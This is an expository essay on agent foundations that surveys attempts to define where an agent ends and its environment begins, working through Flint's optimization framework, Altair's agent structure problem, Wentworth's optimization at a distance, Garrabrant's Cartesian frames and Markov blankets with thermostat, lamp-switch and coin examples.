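These doubts limit how far we can move an agent and expect it to keep working, but we still have to say what we are moving. Anyone who claims that an agent performs worse when its context changes has already separated the agent from its context.

### A thermostat and a bare room

A room with no thermostat can follow exactly the same equation as a room with one. Let $E$ be the temperature outside. At each step the room closes half the gap between its own temperature and $E$, and any machinery inside adds $h$ degrees:

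$$T_{n+1}=T_n+\tfrac12(E-T_n)+h,\qquad\text{which settles at }E+2h$$

In a bare room, $h$ is zero. If it is 20 degrees outside, the rule becomes $T_{n+1}=T_n+\tfrac12(20-T_n)$, the same rule that described the thermostat. If the two rooms started at the same temperature, their readings would be identical for as long as it stayed 20 degrees outside.

For a thermostat to follow that rule at every outside temperature, its machinery must supply $h=\tfrac12(20-E)$, cooling the room when this is negative. When it is 20 degrees outside, the thermostat supplies nothing, and removing it would not change any reading. When it is 5 degrees outside, a room without a thermostat sinks towards 5, and the thermostat has to add 7.5 degrees per step to follow the rule. A heater that always adds 7.5 degrees per step would do equally well at that outside temperature. The table shows where each room settles.

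| Temperature outside | Bare room | Room with fixed heater | Room with thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 35 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| −5 | −5 | 10 | 20 |

In each of the first two rows, one of the other rooms matches the thermostat room, and an observer can't tell the two apart until the weather changes. This supports Flint's emphasis on robustness, since the rooms differ in how many kinds of weather they can cope with, and the observer can find that difference without looking inside the walls.

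But the readings still don't locate the controller, and they may not even show that there is one. If the walls contained wax that melts at 20 degrees, the wax would also hold the room near 20 for a while without any sensor or switch, because it absorbs heat as it melts and gives off heat as it sets.

### Learning which world it is in

Vanessa Kosoy, who called the clause about perturbations in Flint's essay redundant, also has a larger objection. In a review that appears with *The ground of optimization*, Kosoy describes agency as optimization plus learning, so an agent can steer a whole class of possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. Kosoy finds this idea throughout the theory of reinforcement learning.

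The fixed heater works when it is 5 degrees outside because its designer knew the outdoor temperature. A thermostat has to get this information from an outdoor sensor or from how fast the room loses heat. Learning one number is a very modest kind of learning, but it requires something that receives information and acts on it later. A description of the whole room's temperature leaves out the thing that does this.

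Kosoy's practical concern is that a theory of "optimization risks" that ignored learning would have to cover pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, because the climate would be optimizing for heat. These dangers need very different remedies from those for AI. Kosoy also asked for an example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, since Flint's example was a tree. Flint's square-root program might be one, if it counts as AI.

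Kosoy does not defend the boundary in AIXI, however, and suggests in the same review that the entire difficulty of embedded agency may lie in defining learning without an unphysical division between agent and world. A theory of agents needs a learner, but nobody has a fully satisfactory way to separate the learner from what it learns about.

### What the agent is trying to do

Shah also tried to restate the main concepts of AI alignment in Flint's terms. Inner alignment was fairly easy to restate as the requirement that the AI and its user together form an optimizing system for what the user wants. Intent alignment was harder, because an AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, and Shah thought this requires some notion of motivation, which Flint's framework deliberately omits. Shah counted that against the framework. Outer alignment, which concerns whether the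 training objective is the right one, was also hard to express, but Shah took this as a sign that the concept matters less.

Flint agreed about intentions and offered two approximations. An intent-aligned AI might be one that passes the inner alignment test but is less robust, or one that would achieve the goal in many benign environments but could fail after an unlikely mistake. Flint conceded that neither captures the original idea, which involves looking inside the AI and understanding its goals.

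Outward behaviour also doesn't distinguish what a system can do from what it is willing to do. Shah gave the example of locking puppies in cages, which Shah could do but wouldn't. Someone who looked only at behaviour could not tell that Shah was able to do it. Dovetail uses motive to explain why agents seem especially dangerous, since they are "trying" to change things, unlike a ball rolling into a valley.

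One reader wanted to define optimization by the computation a system performs instead of by outcomes. The reader first proposed calling an agent an optimizer if it uses abstractions to plan towards a goal, and admitted that this excludes evolution and probably needs broadening. This definition would get closer to motive than Flint's does, but applying it requires first knowing which computation to inspect.

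### Five parts, and a test for finding one

Dovetail makes the boundary part of its definition. Alex Altair, who wrote the group's wiki and describes it in *About this wiki* as a continual work in progress, gives an agent five parts in Dovetail's *Agent*:

- a boundary, or separation from the environment
- input and output channels
- a world model
- a representation of values
- a mechanism, such as planning or search, that chooses actions using the values and the world model

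Altair justifies the list by asking what it would take to optimize strongly in many environments. The same sequence of actions may improve matters in one environment and make them worse in another. The fixed heater, for example, warms a room to 20 degrees on a cold day but to 35 on a mild one. Something that reliably improves matters must therefore take in information about its environment and choose its actions accordingly. Altair concludes that it must have some kind of model of that environment.

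The argument supports the channels well but the world model less well, since a simple thermostat copes with a range of weather by comparing two temperatures, and the wax copes with some weather without comparing anything. Altair allows that the boundary may be fuzzy and that the world model may be mixed up with the planning. The aim is to say how far a given system is from an ideal agent.

Whether robust optimization implies this inner structure is an open problem. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Altair describes a setting in which one might prove it, but does not yet state a precise conjecture. The setting divides a system into a "policy" and an environment, runs every policy in every environment of some class, and discards the policies that perform badly. The class has to be varied, because if it contained only mazes without loops, a policy of following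 the left wall would always succeed despite having no interesting agent-like structure. Altair also limits the length of a policy's description to exclude giant look-up tables that list a response to every possible history.

Altair says this setting is symmetrical. Each half has a state, receives an input from the other half and sends back an output. The division alone therefore doesn't show which half is the agent, and someone could equally describe the room as steering the thermostat. The researcher introduces the asymmetry by choosing to score the environment's states.

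Dovetail's *Defining agents* lists another of the group's open problems, which is to find a criterion for whether a system contains an agent, and where. Altair proposes a partial test in Dovetail's *Optimizer*. It compares two states of the whole system that differ only in one region. If one state leads to optimization and the other doesn't, that is good evidence for attributing the optimization to that region. For example, the two states might be a house on a 5-degree day with a working thermostat and the same house with a broken one. The house moves toward 20 degrees in the first state and toward 5 in the second, so the thermostat passes the test.

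Altair knows of a case where the test breaks down, in which changing any one part of the state might lead to optimization but changing several together does not. Suppose a room's heating is controlled by two switches, wired like those at the top and bottom of a staircase, so that it works only when exactly one is up. Both start down. Flipping either switch alone sends the room towards 20 degrees, but flipping both leaves it cold. The test therefore attributes the optimization to each switch separately and not to the pair.

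The test also gives wrong answers in more ordinary cases. It finds parts that make a difference, and optimizers are only one kind of such part. A fuse passes because the heating stops when it blows, and Filan's liver passes as an optimizer of income for the same reason. A thermostat with a working spare fails the test, as it fails the comparison test that Filan criticized.

Altair adds that a region may stop being an optimizer if someone moves it or changes its surroundings. For example, a thermostat moved to the boiler cupboard would register the warmth there and leave the bedroom cold. Altair suggests measuring an optimizer's robustness by how much change in its surroundings it can tolerate. That measure, like Shah's definition, requires a boundary between the optimizer and everything else.

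A reader of Flint's essay suggested using statistics to find the part of a system that optimizes. One version of the idea scores a region by how well its present state predicts its future state, after accounting for what the surroundings reveal. A robot that moves a vase would score highly, because its own state predicts what it will do next much better than the state of the room does. A rock would also score highly, so a high score identifies a distinct object but doesn't show that it optimizes.

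### Optimization at a distance

An account that starts with a boundary can also make a rock count as an agent. John Wentworth (2022), in *Optimization at a Distance*, points out that one could draw a boundary around a rock, call everything that crosses it an action or an observation, and say that the rock "wants" to do whatever it does. Boundaries around people are a problem too, because molecules in a person's hair constantly bump into the air, and these collisions cross the boundary without being actions in any ordinary sense. The boundary also shifts, since a driver may identify with the car.

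Wentworth's solution is to count only optimization of things far from the agent. He represents the world as a network of variables that influence one another, and two parts are far apart if many layers of variables lie between them. He had earlier argued, in what he calls the Telephone Theorem, that distant parts interact only through information that survives almost intact from layer to layer. This information is usually a small summary of what happens nearby, and he defines actions and observations as the contents of that summary. For a thermostat, "boiler on" is an action because it affects the room an hour later. Most of the jostling of air against the metal strip has no such effect, so it doesn't count.

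The definition doesn't fully fix where the boundary goes. The same summary passes through every layer on the way to a distant party, so the boundary can move from one layer to the next and still describe the same agent. For example, it could go around a person or around a person in a car, because both can have the same effect on the distant party.

One objection is that any distant goal can be rewritten as a goal about the agent's own actions. If $u(X)$ is the value of a distant outcome $X$, then an equivalent value for the actions $A$ is

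$$u'(A)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,u(X)\mid do(A)\,]$$

which is the average value of the outcome when someone sets the actions to $A$. A preference for a warm room at midnight thus becomes a preference about switch positions now. Wentworth accepts this but notes that the reverse doesn't always work. The rock's supposed preference for doing what it does need not correspond to a preference about anything far away. The essay does not prove that some systems optimize at a distance and others don't, and Wentworth left that for later work.

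A commenter, aysja, then added a person to the rock example. Suppose someone presses buttons according to the rock's internal state, and the buttons have effects far away. Drawing the boundary around either the rock or the person alone seems wrong, since each relies on the other, but drawing it around both seems odd when the person is clearly the optimizer. Wentworth replied that the essay wasn't meant to identify the natural boundaries. It gives one necessary condition, and the rock fails another, robustness to changes in the environment.

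The example is harder to dismiss if we replace the rock with the metal strip from a thermostat, and the person works the boiler according to how far the strip bends. Leaving out the strip would then seem wrong, because its shape carries information about the room. The wiring is the same in both cases, so distance can't explain the difference.

Another commenter asked about an agent that cares only about things very close to itself. Wentworth answered that such an agent would stay in its corner of the universe and mostly not matter to anyone else. That is a sensible reason to first study agents that care about more distant things, but distance here determines which agents are worth worrying about and leaves open what an agent is.

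### Trees, people and the questions that need a line

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint argues that people look for an agent inside every optimizing system because they believe they have a centralized mind with centralized intentions, and they expect the same arrangement elsewhere. Flint thinks this is misleading because most optimizing systems have no such centre and human minds are far less centralized than they seem.

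The tree, which has no separate engine, supports the first claim. Anyone who thinks optimization requires a separate optimizer has to show why the tree is not a counterexample, and none of the arguments for a boundary shows this.

The second claim is also somewhat persuasive. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) discusses proposals for AI that helps people achieve their goals. It starts from the premise that a person's goals are underdetermined and open to manipulation, which makes it very hard to find a principled difference between giving someone information and brainwashing them. Drawing a boundary around the person's body doesn't determine which goals belong to the person.

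But a tree still has an outside, even though it has no separate engine. A gardener can dig up a young tree and plant it in another garden, where it will grow if the soil is good enough. In Shah's terms, the sapling is an object that solves the task of producing a full-grown tree in many different gardens. We can't describe moving the tree without saying where the tree stops and the garden begins.

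We can ask whether a room will reach 20 degrees, how soon, and in what weather without deciding where the thermostat ends. To ask whose goal that temperature is, or what something is trying to do, we have to point to a part of the system, though its edges can be vague. To ask what that part has learned, we also have to tell its inside from its outside, because the information has to come in from elsewhere. Asking whether it can transfer to a new environment is the most demanding case, because we have to be able to replace everything outside the boundary while keeping the inside the same.

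## Cartesian frames, 2020 to 2022

Scott Garrabrant, who wrote "Embedded Agency" with Demski, has built a theory on tables in which each column is a different environment, so reading along one row keeps the agent the same while replacing everything around it. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) treats the line between agent and environment as a way of dividing up the world, which someone can exchange for another. The theory is mostly about how different divisions of the same world relate to each other.

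### A lamp with two switches

Suppose a lamp has two switches, one next to Ann and one next to Ben, and lights only when both are up. Each person raises their own switch whenever they find it down. The lamp therefore soon comes on wherever the switches start, and does so again if a visitor lowers one. In Flint's terms, the lamp, the wiring and the two people form an optimizing system whose target region is one of the four possible switch settings, the one with both up, but this description doesn't specify who controls the lamp.

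A Cartesian frame consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that gives the world resulting from each pair:

$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot\,:A\times E\to W$$

Here $W$ is the set of possible worlds, and $a\cdot e$ is the world that results from agent option $a$ and environment option $e$. Mathematicians already studied these objects under the name of Chu spaces. If the worlds record only whether the lamp is on, Ann's frame is this matrix:

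$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{Ben up} & \text{Ben down}\\ \hline \text{Ann up} & \text{on} & \text{off}\\ \text{Ann down} & \text{off} & \text{off}\end{array}$$

Ben is part of Ann's environment, so Ben's options are the columns. If we treat the two of them as one agent, the environment has nothing left to settle and the matrix has a single column:

$$\begin{array}{c|c} & \text{(nothing to settle)}\\ \hline \text{both up} & \text{on}\\ \text{only Ann up} & \text{off}\\ \text{only Ben up} & \text{off}\\ \text{both down} & \text{off}\end{array}$$

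An event is a set $S$ of worlds, such as those in which the lamp is on. An agent can ensure $S$ if at least one row lies entirely inside $S$, and can prevent $S$ if at least one row lies entirely outside it:

$$\text{ensure: }\exists a\,\forall e,\ a\cdot e\in S\qquad\qquad \text{prevent: }\exists a\,\forall e,\ a\cdot e\notin S$$

An agent controls $S$ if it can both ensure $S$ and prevent it. Ann can ensure "off" by keeping the switch down, but no row of Ann's matrix contains only "on", so Ann doesn't control the lamp, and neither does Ben. The pair can ensure either outcome, so it controls the lamp. The wiring, the habits and the target region are the same in both descriptions, and the only change is that Ben's options have moved from the columns to the rows.

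Garrabrant hoped that defining outputs as whatever an agent can force to be true would make a theory less sensitive to the position of the boundary. We would no longer need to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words. The lamp example suggests that this works for small shifts. Ann's matrix is the same whether she ends at the fingertip or at the switch, but it still matters a great deal whether Ben is inside or outside the boundary.

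The definitions are also strict. In one of Garrabrant's examples, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and the only possible environments are rain and sun. The agent controls whether it has an umbrella. Garrabrant then adds a third environment, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, and the agent no longer controls anything, because every row now contains the meteor. Likewise, the pair loses control of the lamp if we add a column for a dead bulb. An operation called "assuming" deletes columns, so we can still say the pair controls the lamp assuming the bulb works.

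### Observing

Garrabrant defines observation by what the agent's choices can depend on, because a Cartesian frame lacks the standard loop's channel for carrying observations to the agent. An agent can observe $S$ if, for any two of its options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it has an option that amounts to "do $a_0$ if $S$ holds, and otherwise do $a_1$".

Applying this to Ben's switch requires worlds that record both switches. "ud" is the world where Ann's switch is up and Ben's is down, and so on. Ann's original options are the top two rows below. If she can see Ben's switch before choosing, she has two more.

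$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{Ben up} & \text{Ben down}\\ \hline \text{up} & uu & ud\\ \text{down} & du & dd\\ \text{same as Ben} & uu & dd\\ \text{opposite of Ben} & du & ud\end{array}$$

With only the top two rows, Ann cannot observe Ben's switch, because no option makes Ann's choice depend on it. With all four rows, Ann can observe it, because every conditional policy has a row. Ann can then also ensure that the two switches match, but still cannot ensure that the lamp is on.

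Ann cannot observe the lamp itself in either version. Suppose she had the option "down if the lamp is on, up if it is off", and Ben's switch were up. If the lamp is on, this option puts Ann's switch down, so the lamp is off. If the lamp is off, the option puts her switch up, so the lamp is on. Both cases are contradictory, so no row can satisfy this option.

A theorem in *Cartesian Frames*, the slides for a talk by Garrabrant (2020), generalizes the point by showing that an agent with at least one possible environment cannot both control and observe the same event. If the agent observes an event, each column lies entirely inside or entirely outside it. If the agent controls the event, one row lies inside it and another outside, so every column contains worlds both inside and outside the event.

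This has odd consequences. The pair, which can make the lamp do anything, can't observe whether it is on. A spectator with only one option can observe everything, because a policy that switches between that option and itself is just that option. Garrabrant acknowledges that one might expect the opposite, but says the closest thing to an input in a theory about choices is whatever the choices can depend on.

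A real Ann can look at the lamp and then move the switch. To represent this, each world must be a whole history and each option a whole policy. Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter explains the method with a game of chess. White's first move cannot depend on Black's reply, so the reply is not observable in White's frame for the whole game. If we treat White's first move as part of the environment, the agent that makes White's later moves can observe Black's reply. Repeating this gives a series of frames in which the agent controls less and observes more, which lets Garrabrant recover an order in time from a formalism that doesn't assume one.

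### Comparing frames

Three of the four rows in the pair's matrix are identical. In *Cartesian Frames*, a paper with the same title as the slides, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) argue that two options leading to the same world in every environment are the same act for the agent. They treat two frames as equivalent ("biextensionally equivalent") if, after we delete duplicate rows and columns, the matrices differ at most in the labels and order of those that remain. Deleting the duplicates reduces the pair's matrix to two rows, "on" and "off".

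Which rows are duplicates depends on how much detail the worlds record. If they record both switches, the pair's four options all differ. In the four-row matrix where Ann sees Ben's switch, recording less detail creates duplicates. If we replace $uu$ with "on" and the other worlds with "off", "same as Ben" becomes identical to "up", and "opposite of Ben" to "down". The matrix then reduces to Ann's original one, so seeing Ben's switch gives her no extra control over the lamp.

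Frames over the same worlds can also be mapped to one another. A map, or morphism, from $(A,E,\cdot)$ to $(B,F,\star)$ is a pair of functions, $g$ from $A$ to $B$ and $h$ from $F$ back to $E$, such that

$$a\cdot h(f)=g(a)\star f\qquad\text{for all }a\in A,\ f\in F$$

Garrabrant describes a morphism from one Cartesian frame to another as an interface through which the agent of the first frame can act in the environment of the second. Translating the agent's option into the second frame must produce the same world as translating the environment's option back into the first. If such a morphism exists, the second agent is at least as strong as the first.

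Two maps go from Ann's frame to the pair's. The pair's environment has only one option, and $h$ must send it to "Ben up" or "Ben down". If it goes to "Ben up", $g$ sends Ann's "up" to the pair's "on" and Ann's "down" to "off". If it goes to "Ben down", $g$ sends both to "off". No map goes in the other direction, because it would have to send the pair's "on" to an option of Ann's that lights the lamp whatever Ben does, and she has none. The pair is therefore strictly stronger than Ann.

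Transposing the matrix, so that rows become columns, swaps agent and environment. Ann's matrix is symmetric, so its transpose looks the same, but now Ben chooses the row. The transpose of the pair's matrix has a single row and represents a spectator with no choice, while something else determines whether the lamp is on. Every definition for agents has a counterpart for environments. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) notes the same symmetry in reinforcement learning, where swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment. As in Altair's setting for the agent structure problem, the mathematics doesn't show which half is the agent.

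### Subagents and a corporation

The maps make precise the sense in which Ann is part of the pair. The agent of $(A,E,\cdot)$ is a subagent of the agent of $(B,F,\star)$ if, for every $e$ in $E$, some map $(g,h)$ from the first frame to the second has $h(f)=e$ for some $f$ in $F$. Ann meets this condition because the two maps above reach both "Ben up" and "Ben down", the only elements of Ann's environment. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* (2020) describes a subagent more intuitively as playing a game whose stakes are what the larger agent does. Here, Ann and Ben's choices determine what the pair does, which determines whether the lamp is on.

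The definition covers two relationships that seem different. The first is between a member and a team, such as Ann and the pair. We get from the pair to Ann by moving Ben's choice into the environment, which is called externalizing. The second is between an agent after it makes a commitment and the same agent before. If Ann tapes the switch down, the row "Ann up" disappears, and the remaining agent is a subagent of the earlier Ann. Garrabrant argues that both relationships are special cases of one concept. To support this, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent is a member of some team, where that team is the larger agent after a commitment.

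The main example of subagents is a corporation, which can be described at successive levels as a single agent, as a sales department and a finance department, or as individual employees. An assistant in sales can be a subagent of that department and of the whole corporation without being a subagent of finance. The relation is transitive, so any subagent of the sales department is also a subagent of the corporation.

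Suppose a contract takes effect only if both departments sign it. The matrix is the same as for the lamp, with "signs" in place of "up". Either department can block the contract, but only the corporation controls whether it takes effect. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast this difference in power with social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, where the individuals and the group rank the same set of alternatives.

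Subagency is not quite the same as being a part, because two agents with non-equivalent frames can be subagents of each other. Suppose a team has to choose between cake and pie, and its leader, Alice, can choose cake, choose pie or leave the decision to Bob. Alice is a subagent of the team. But if she commits to never delegating, her remaining options are cake and pie, which are also the team's options, so the team is a subagent of Alice too.

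The members' frames also don't always determine the team's frame. In a similar example about a button, Shah points out that each player's frame shows only that something in the environment can press the button, which might be the other player or a third person. A finer set of worlds that recorded who pressed the button would distinguish these cases.

### What a frame leaves out

Any two sets form a Cartesian frame when combined with a function that maps each pair of elements, one from each set, to a world. Shah illustrates this with an example in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight and the ice sheets "choose" whether to melt. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if one does and cool if neither does. The atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral or prevent it from being hot, although Shah thinks nobody should model it as an agent. A frame represents a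 division but doesn't specify whether either side is an agent, so Shah warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

Nor does a frame say which division is right. If we add a column for a dead bulb to the pair's matrix and delete the duplicate rows, we get

$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{bulb works} & \text{bulb dead}\\ \hline \text{both up} & \text{on} & \text{off}\\ \text{otherwise} & \text{off} & \text{off}\end{array}$$

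This is Ann's matrix with the bulb in place of Ben. The formalism treats Ben and the bulb alike, so we can't use it to show that Ben belongs on the agent's side and the bulb doesn't.

The theory describes what an agent could do and leaves out what it actually does or ought to do. It contains no probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues list as future work. More fundamentally, someone has to provide the rows. Given their habits, Ann and Ben always end up with both switches up, so the other entries in the matrix describe things that never happen. The formalism assumes that the agent can choose freely, so, as Shah notes, it does not apply directly to deterministic physical laws. Frames give a precise way to write down the division between agent and environment that Demski and Garrabrant called "most of the work", but someone still has to make that division.

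Shah nevertheless welcomed the sequence because alignment researchers had long discussed where to draw the line around an agent without a good formalism for comparing the possible lines. If one person says that Ann has no control over whether the lamp comes on and another says that people control it, both can be right. The maps between their frames show how the two statements are consistent.

Garrabrant was dissatisfied for another reason, explained in AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview with Filan. Writing the function's input as $A\times E$ already assumes that one can vary the agent and the environment independently. Garrabrant wanted to derive that independence, which led to a successor theory, finite factored sets. In the new theory, a team's output screens off its members from the world. Once we know how the pair set the switches, learning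 about Ann's deliberations tells us nothing more about the lamp. This definition also applies to things nobody would call agents, which Garrabrant saw as an advantage because it avoids having to decide what counts as one. Garrabrant also admitted to being more confused than before about how to define an agent.

The most direct later extension is *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024). Marks treats a language model as a simulator of many characters and gives each one its own dimension, so three agents would need a three-dimensional array of worlds instead of a matrix. Marks also weakens "ensure" to "manage", which means bringing about an outcome with at least some minimum probability, given how the other agents behave. If Ben raises the switch nine times out of ten, Ann can manage "on" at 90% without being able to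 ensure it. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies subagents with a different formalism, in which an agent is a probabilistic model over outcomes and subagents have their own preferences. With this formalism, one can ask whether the members of a group want the same thing as the group. Garrabrant and colleagues also raise this question, but knowing only the agents' options is not enough to answer it.

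### Dividing objects and factoring states

A frame need not follow the edges of physical things. Garrabrant (2022), in *Boundaries vs Frames*, imagines a world made of basic objects, such as atoms or the cells in the Game of Life, each of which can be in various states. We can point to an agent by listing the objects inside it, which partitions the set of objects into an agent part and an environment part. Or we can factor the state space, the set of all the states the whole world could be in, so that every state is a combination of one agent state and one environment state. If $r$ is the set of objects and $S$ the state space, the two approaches are

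$$r=a\sqcup e\qquad\text{and}\qquad S=A\times E$$

The first adds two collections of objects, and Garrabrant calls it a boundary in this essay. The second multiplies two sets of states, and he calls it a frame. This use of "frame" is stricter than before, since each state of the world must now come from exactly one pair.

Every boundary gives a frame, because the objects on each side have their own possible states, but some frames don't correspond to any boundary. The two switches together have four states, which we can factor into the position of Ann's switch and the position of Ben's, following the physical division. We can also factor them in two other ways, using the position of one switch, either Ann's or Ben's, and whether the two switches match. Each state still corresponds to exactly one pair of answers, but whether the switches match isn't the state of either switch, so these two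 factorings don't correspond to a boundary between objects.

Garrabrant prefers frames mainly because the world does not come already divided into objects. Any list of objects is itself a way of factoring the state space, and it may be a bad one. Someone who looks for boundaries between given objects therefore starts with half the problem already solved. Garrabrant adds that this argument is weaker than it sounds, because listing objects and drawing boundaries are different kinds of operation.

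The list of objects works fairly well for a physical organism or a country, but much less well for a gene, a meme or an algorithm. Suppose two robots running the same program replace Ann and Ben. The switches then always match, and the lamp is on exactly when the program's output is "up". In a frame whose agent is the program, the agent can ensure either "on" or "off". But neither robot contains the program the way it contains its own motor, and no line around a set of atoms separates the program's choice from everything else. Garrabrant calls things like this program informational organisms and predicts that they will become more powerful relative to physical ones. The same difficulty arises for a physical organism if something in its environment predicts it, because its choice then affects the prediction as well as its body.

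The divisions so far have been thin: everything is either inside or outside. A thick boundary is a region that belongs to both. Consider the air inside a thermostat's casing and the air outside it, and suppose temperature varies continuously from one to the other. Both must agree with the temperature of the casing where they meet it. The inside and the outside are therefore not independent, since an inside that reaches 18 degrees at the casing cannot go with an outside that reaches 19 there. But once we know that the casing is at 18, any inside that fits can go with any outside that fits. If $b$ is a state of the boundary and $A_b$ and $E_b$ are the inside and outside states that agree with it, then

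$$S=\bigcup_{b}A_b\times E_b$$

The boundary thus screens off the inside from the outside in terms of what is possible rather than what is probable. With a thin boundary there is only one $b$, and the formula reduces to $S=A\times E$. Garrabrant suggests that the history of an agent's development might count as part of its boundary, because it also helps screen the agent off from its environment. Maintaining a boundary then means keeping information in, which Garrabrant compares to privacy, and keeping outside influences from controlling the inside, which Garrabrant compares to free will.

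Andrew Critch, whose work on boundaries had prompted the essay, agreed with the distinction but objected to the terms. Critch wanted "boundary" to cover social boundaries too, which often have no simple description in terms of particles. Critch proposed "part" and "partition" for objects, and "factor" and "factorization" for states. A boundary could then be either a part, $b$ in $v\sqcup b\sqcup e$, or a factor, $B$ in $V\times B\times E$, where $v$ and $V$ stand for the interior. Critch also suggested renaming Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorizations". Garrabrant, who was already unhappy with the essay's language, accepted the general convention but saw little benefit in renaming Cartesian frames. Another commenter thought that Garrabrant wanted a language for agent foundations in general, while Critch wanted a necessary condition for an agent to be present in a particular system.

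### Target regions as ensurable events

In *Beware over-use of the agent model* (2021), Flint argues that the agent model is a good lens, but that people who have only one lens can't tell its flaws from features of the world. In the discussion below the essay, a commenter noticed that Flint's theory describes optimization without dividing the system, whereas Cartesian frames divide the system without describing optimization. The commenter suggested combining them. An optimizing agent would be one with an option $a$ that leads to a target set $S$ across some large subset $E'$ of the possible environments:

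$$\exists a\in A\ \ \forall e\in E':\ a\cdot e\in S$$

The agent must also actually choose $a$. If $E'$ were all of $E$, this would mean that $S$ is ensurable. With a smaller $E'$, it means that $S$ is ensurable if the environment is in $E'$. In this translation, $E'$ stands for both the basin of attraction and the disturbances, and $S$ contains the histories in which the world moves towards Flint's target region. Flint felt there was a real question here but couldn't yet say what it was, and offered to help the commenter turn the idea into an essay.

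The earlier table comparing heating arrangements becomes a Cartesian frame when transposed, with a row for each arrangement and a column for each outdoor temperature. Every entry in the thermostat's row lies in the target region, so the row ensures the target. The fixed heater reaches the target in only one of the three environments. The size of $E'$ is thus a rough measure of robustness.

But the agent in this frame is whoever chooses the heating, and the thermostat is only one of the options. To make the thermostat the agent, we would need rows for the different ways it could respond to temperature. Its wiring implements only one of them, and it is unclear in what sense the thermostat chooses that one. Requiring the agent to choose $a$ therefore brings back the question of motive that Flint's definition avoided.

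The translation also has trouble with disturbances to the agent, which the commenter noticed and found confusing. Flint's basin contains states of the whole system, so a disturbance may affect any part of the system. In the translation, only the environment varies while the agent's option stays fixed. If heat warps the thermostat's metal strip, the thermostat no longer follows the policy in its row. We could add a column for a warped strip, but that would move the boundary by making the strip's condition part of the environment. For Flint's tree, it is hard to see what would be left on the agent's side after a few such moves.

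The translation also needs a restriction on the target, because any agent with at least one option can ensure the set of all worlds. Flint rules out such cases by requiring the target to be small compared with the basin. But a small target isn't enough. If the bulb is dead, the lamp stays off whatever Ann does, so every option satisfies the formula for "off". Requiring Ann to be able to prevent the event as well would exclude this case, but whether an agent can prevent something depends on which options we list. None of the three heating arrangements misses 20 degrees in all three kinds of weather, so someone choosing among them can't prevent a 20-degree room. They could if we added a heater that is always on full.

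In Flint's description, the lamp has a single target region, since it comes back on after anyone lowers a switch. In the translation, whether "on" counts as a target depends on the frame. Ann and Ben together can ensure "on". Ann alone can bring it about only in the environment where Ben's switch is up, which is one column out of two, and the proposal doesn't specify whether that is enough.

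## Markov blankets and the dispute over what they show

A Markov blanket is a probabilistic version of Garrabrant's thick boundary, which is defined in terms of possibilities. Once we know the state of the blanket, nothing outside it tells us any more about the inside. Researchers can estimate probabilities from data, so a blanket looks like a boundary they could discover rather than choose. Many papers in neuroscience and philosophy use blankets this way, and many others argue that this is a mistake.

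### Three coins

Let $E$ stand for an environment, $B$ for a boundary and $V$ for what lies inside it. (The last letter comes from "viscera", Critch's word for an interior.) Each is a coin that shows heads or tails. $E$ is a fair coin. $B$ copies $E$ but gets it wrong 10% of the time, and $V$ copies $B$ with the same rate of error. In 1,000 runs we would expect these counts:

| $B$ | $V$ | Runs with $E$ heads | Runs with $E$ tails | Share with $E$ heads |
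|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 405 | 45 | 90% |
| heads | tails | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| tails | heads | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| tails | tails | 45 | 405 | 10% |

If we ignore $B$, then $V$ is a fairly good guide to $E$. It shows heads in 500 runs, and $E$ is heads in 410 of them, or 82%. But if we can see $B$, looking at $V$ as well is a waste of time. When $B$ is heads, $E$ is heads in 90% of runs whatever $V$ shows. This is conditional independence. In symbols, $E$ and $V$ are conditionally independent given $B$ if, for all values of the three,

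$$P(e,v\mid b)=P(e\mid b)\,P(v\mid b)$$

Mutual information puts a number on how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(E;V)=\sum_{e,v}P(e,v)\,\log_2\frac{P(e,v)}{P(e)\,P(v)}$$

$E$ and $V$ match with probability 0.82 and differ with probability 0.18, so their mutual information is $0.82\log_2 1.64+0.18\log_2 0.36$, or about 0.32 bits. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty, so knowing $V$ removes about a third of the uncertainty about $E$. Knowing $B$, which is one copying step closer to $E$, removes 0.53 bits. Given $B$, the mutual information between $E$ and $V$ is zero.

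The numbers would be the same if $V$ were the original coin and $E$ the copy of a copy, so they show that $B$ lies between the other two but not which one is the inside.

### The blanket of a node

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences, without ever forming a loop. A variable's parents are those with arrows into it, and its children are those it has arrows into. The blanket of a variable $x$ consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents:

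$$\text{mb}(x)=\text{pa}(x)\cup\text{ch}(x)\cup\text{copa}(x)$$

In the coin chain, the blanket of $V$ is $B$, and the blanket of $B$ consists of $E$ and $V$. Pearl originally used "Markov blanket" for any set of variables that screens off a variable from all the others, and "Markov boundary" for the smallest such set, but many later writers use "blanket" for the smallest set.

The children's other parents are the surprising part of the definition. Suppose that Ann and Ben each set a switch by tossing a coin, and their lamp is on only when both switches are up. Learning the position of Ben's switch alone doesn't change the chance that Ann's is up. But if we see that the lamp is off, the chance that Ann's switch is up is one in three. If we then learn that Ben's is up, the chance drops to zero, and if we learn that Ben's is down, it rises to a half. Ben's switch therefore belongs to the blanket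 of Ann's, although neither switch affects the other.

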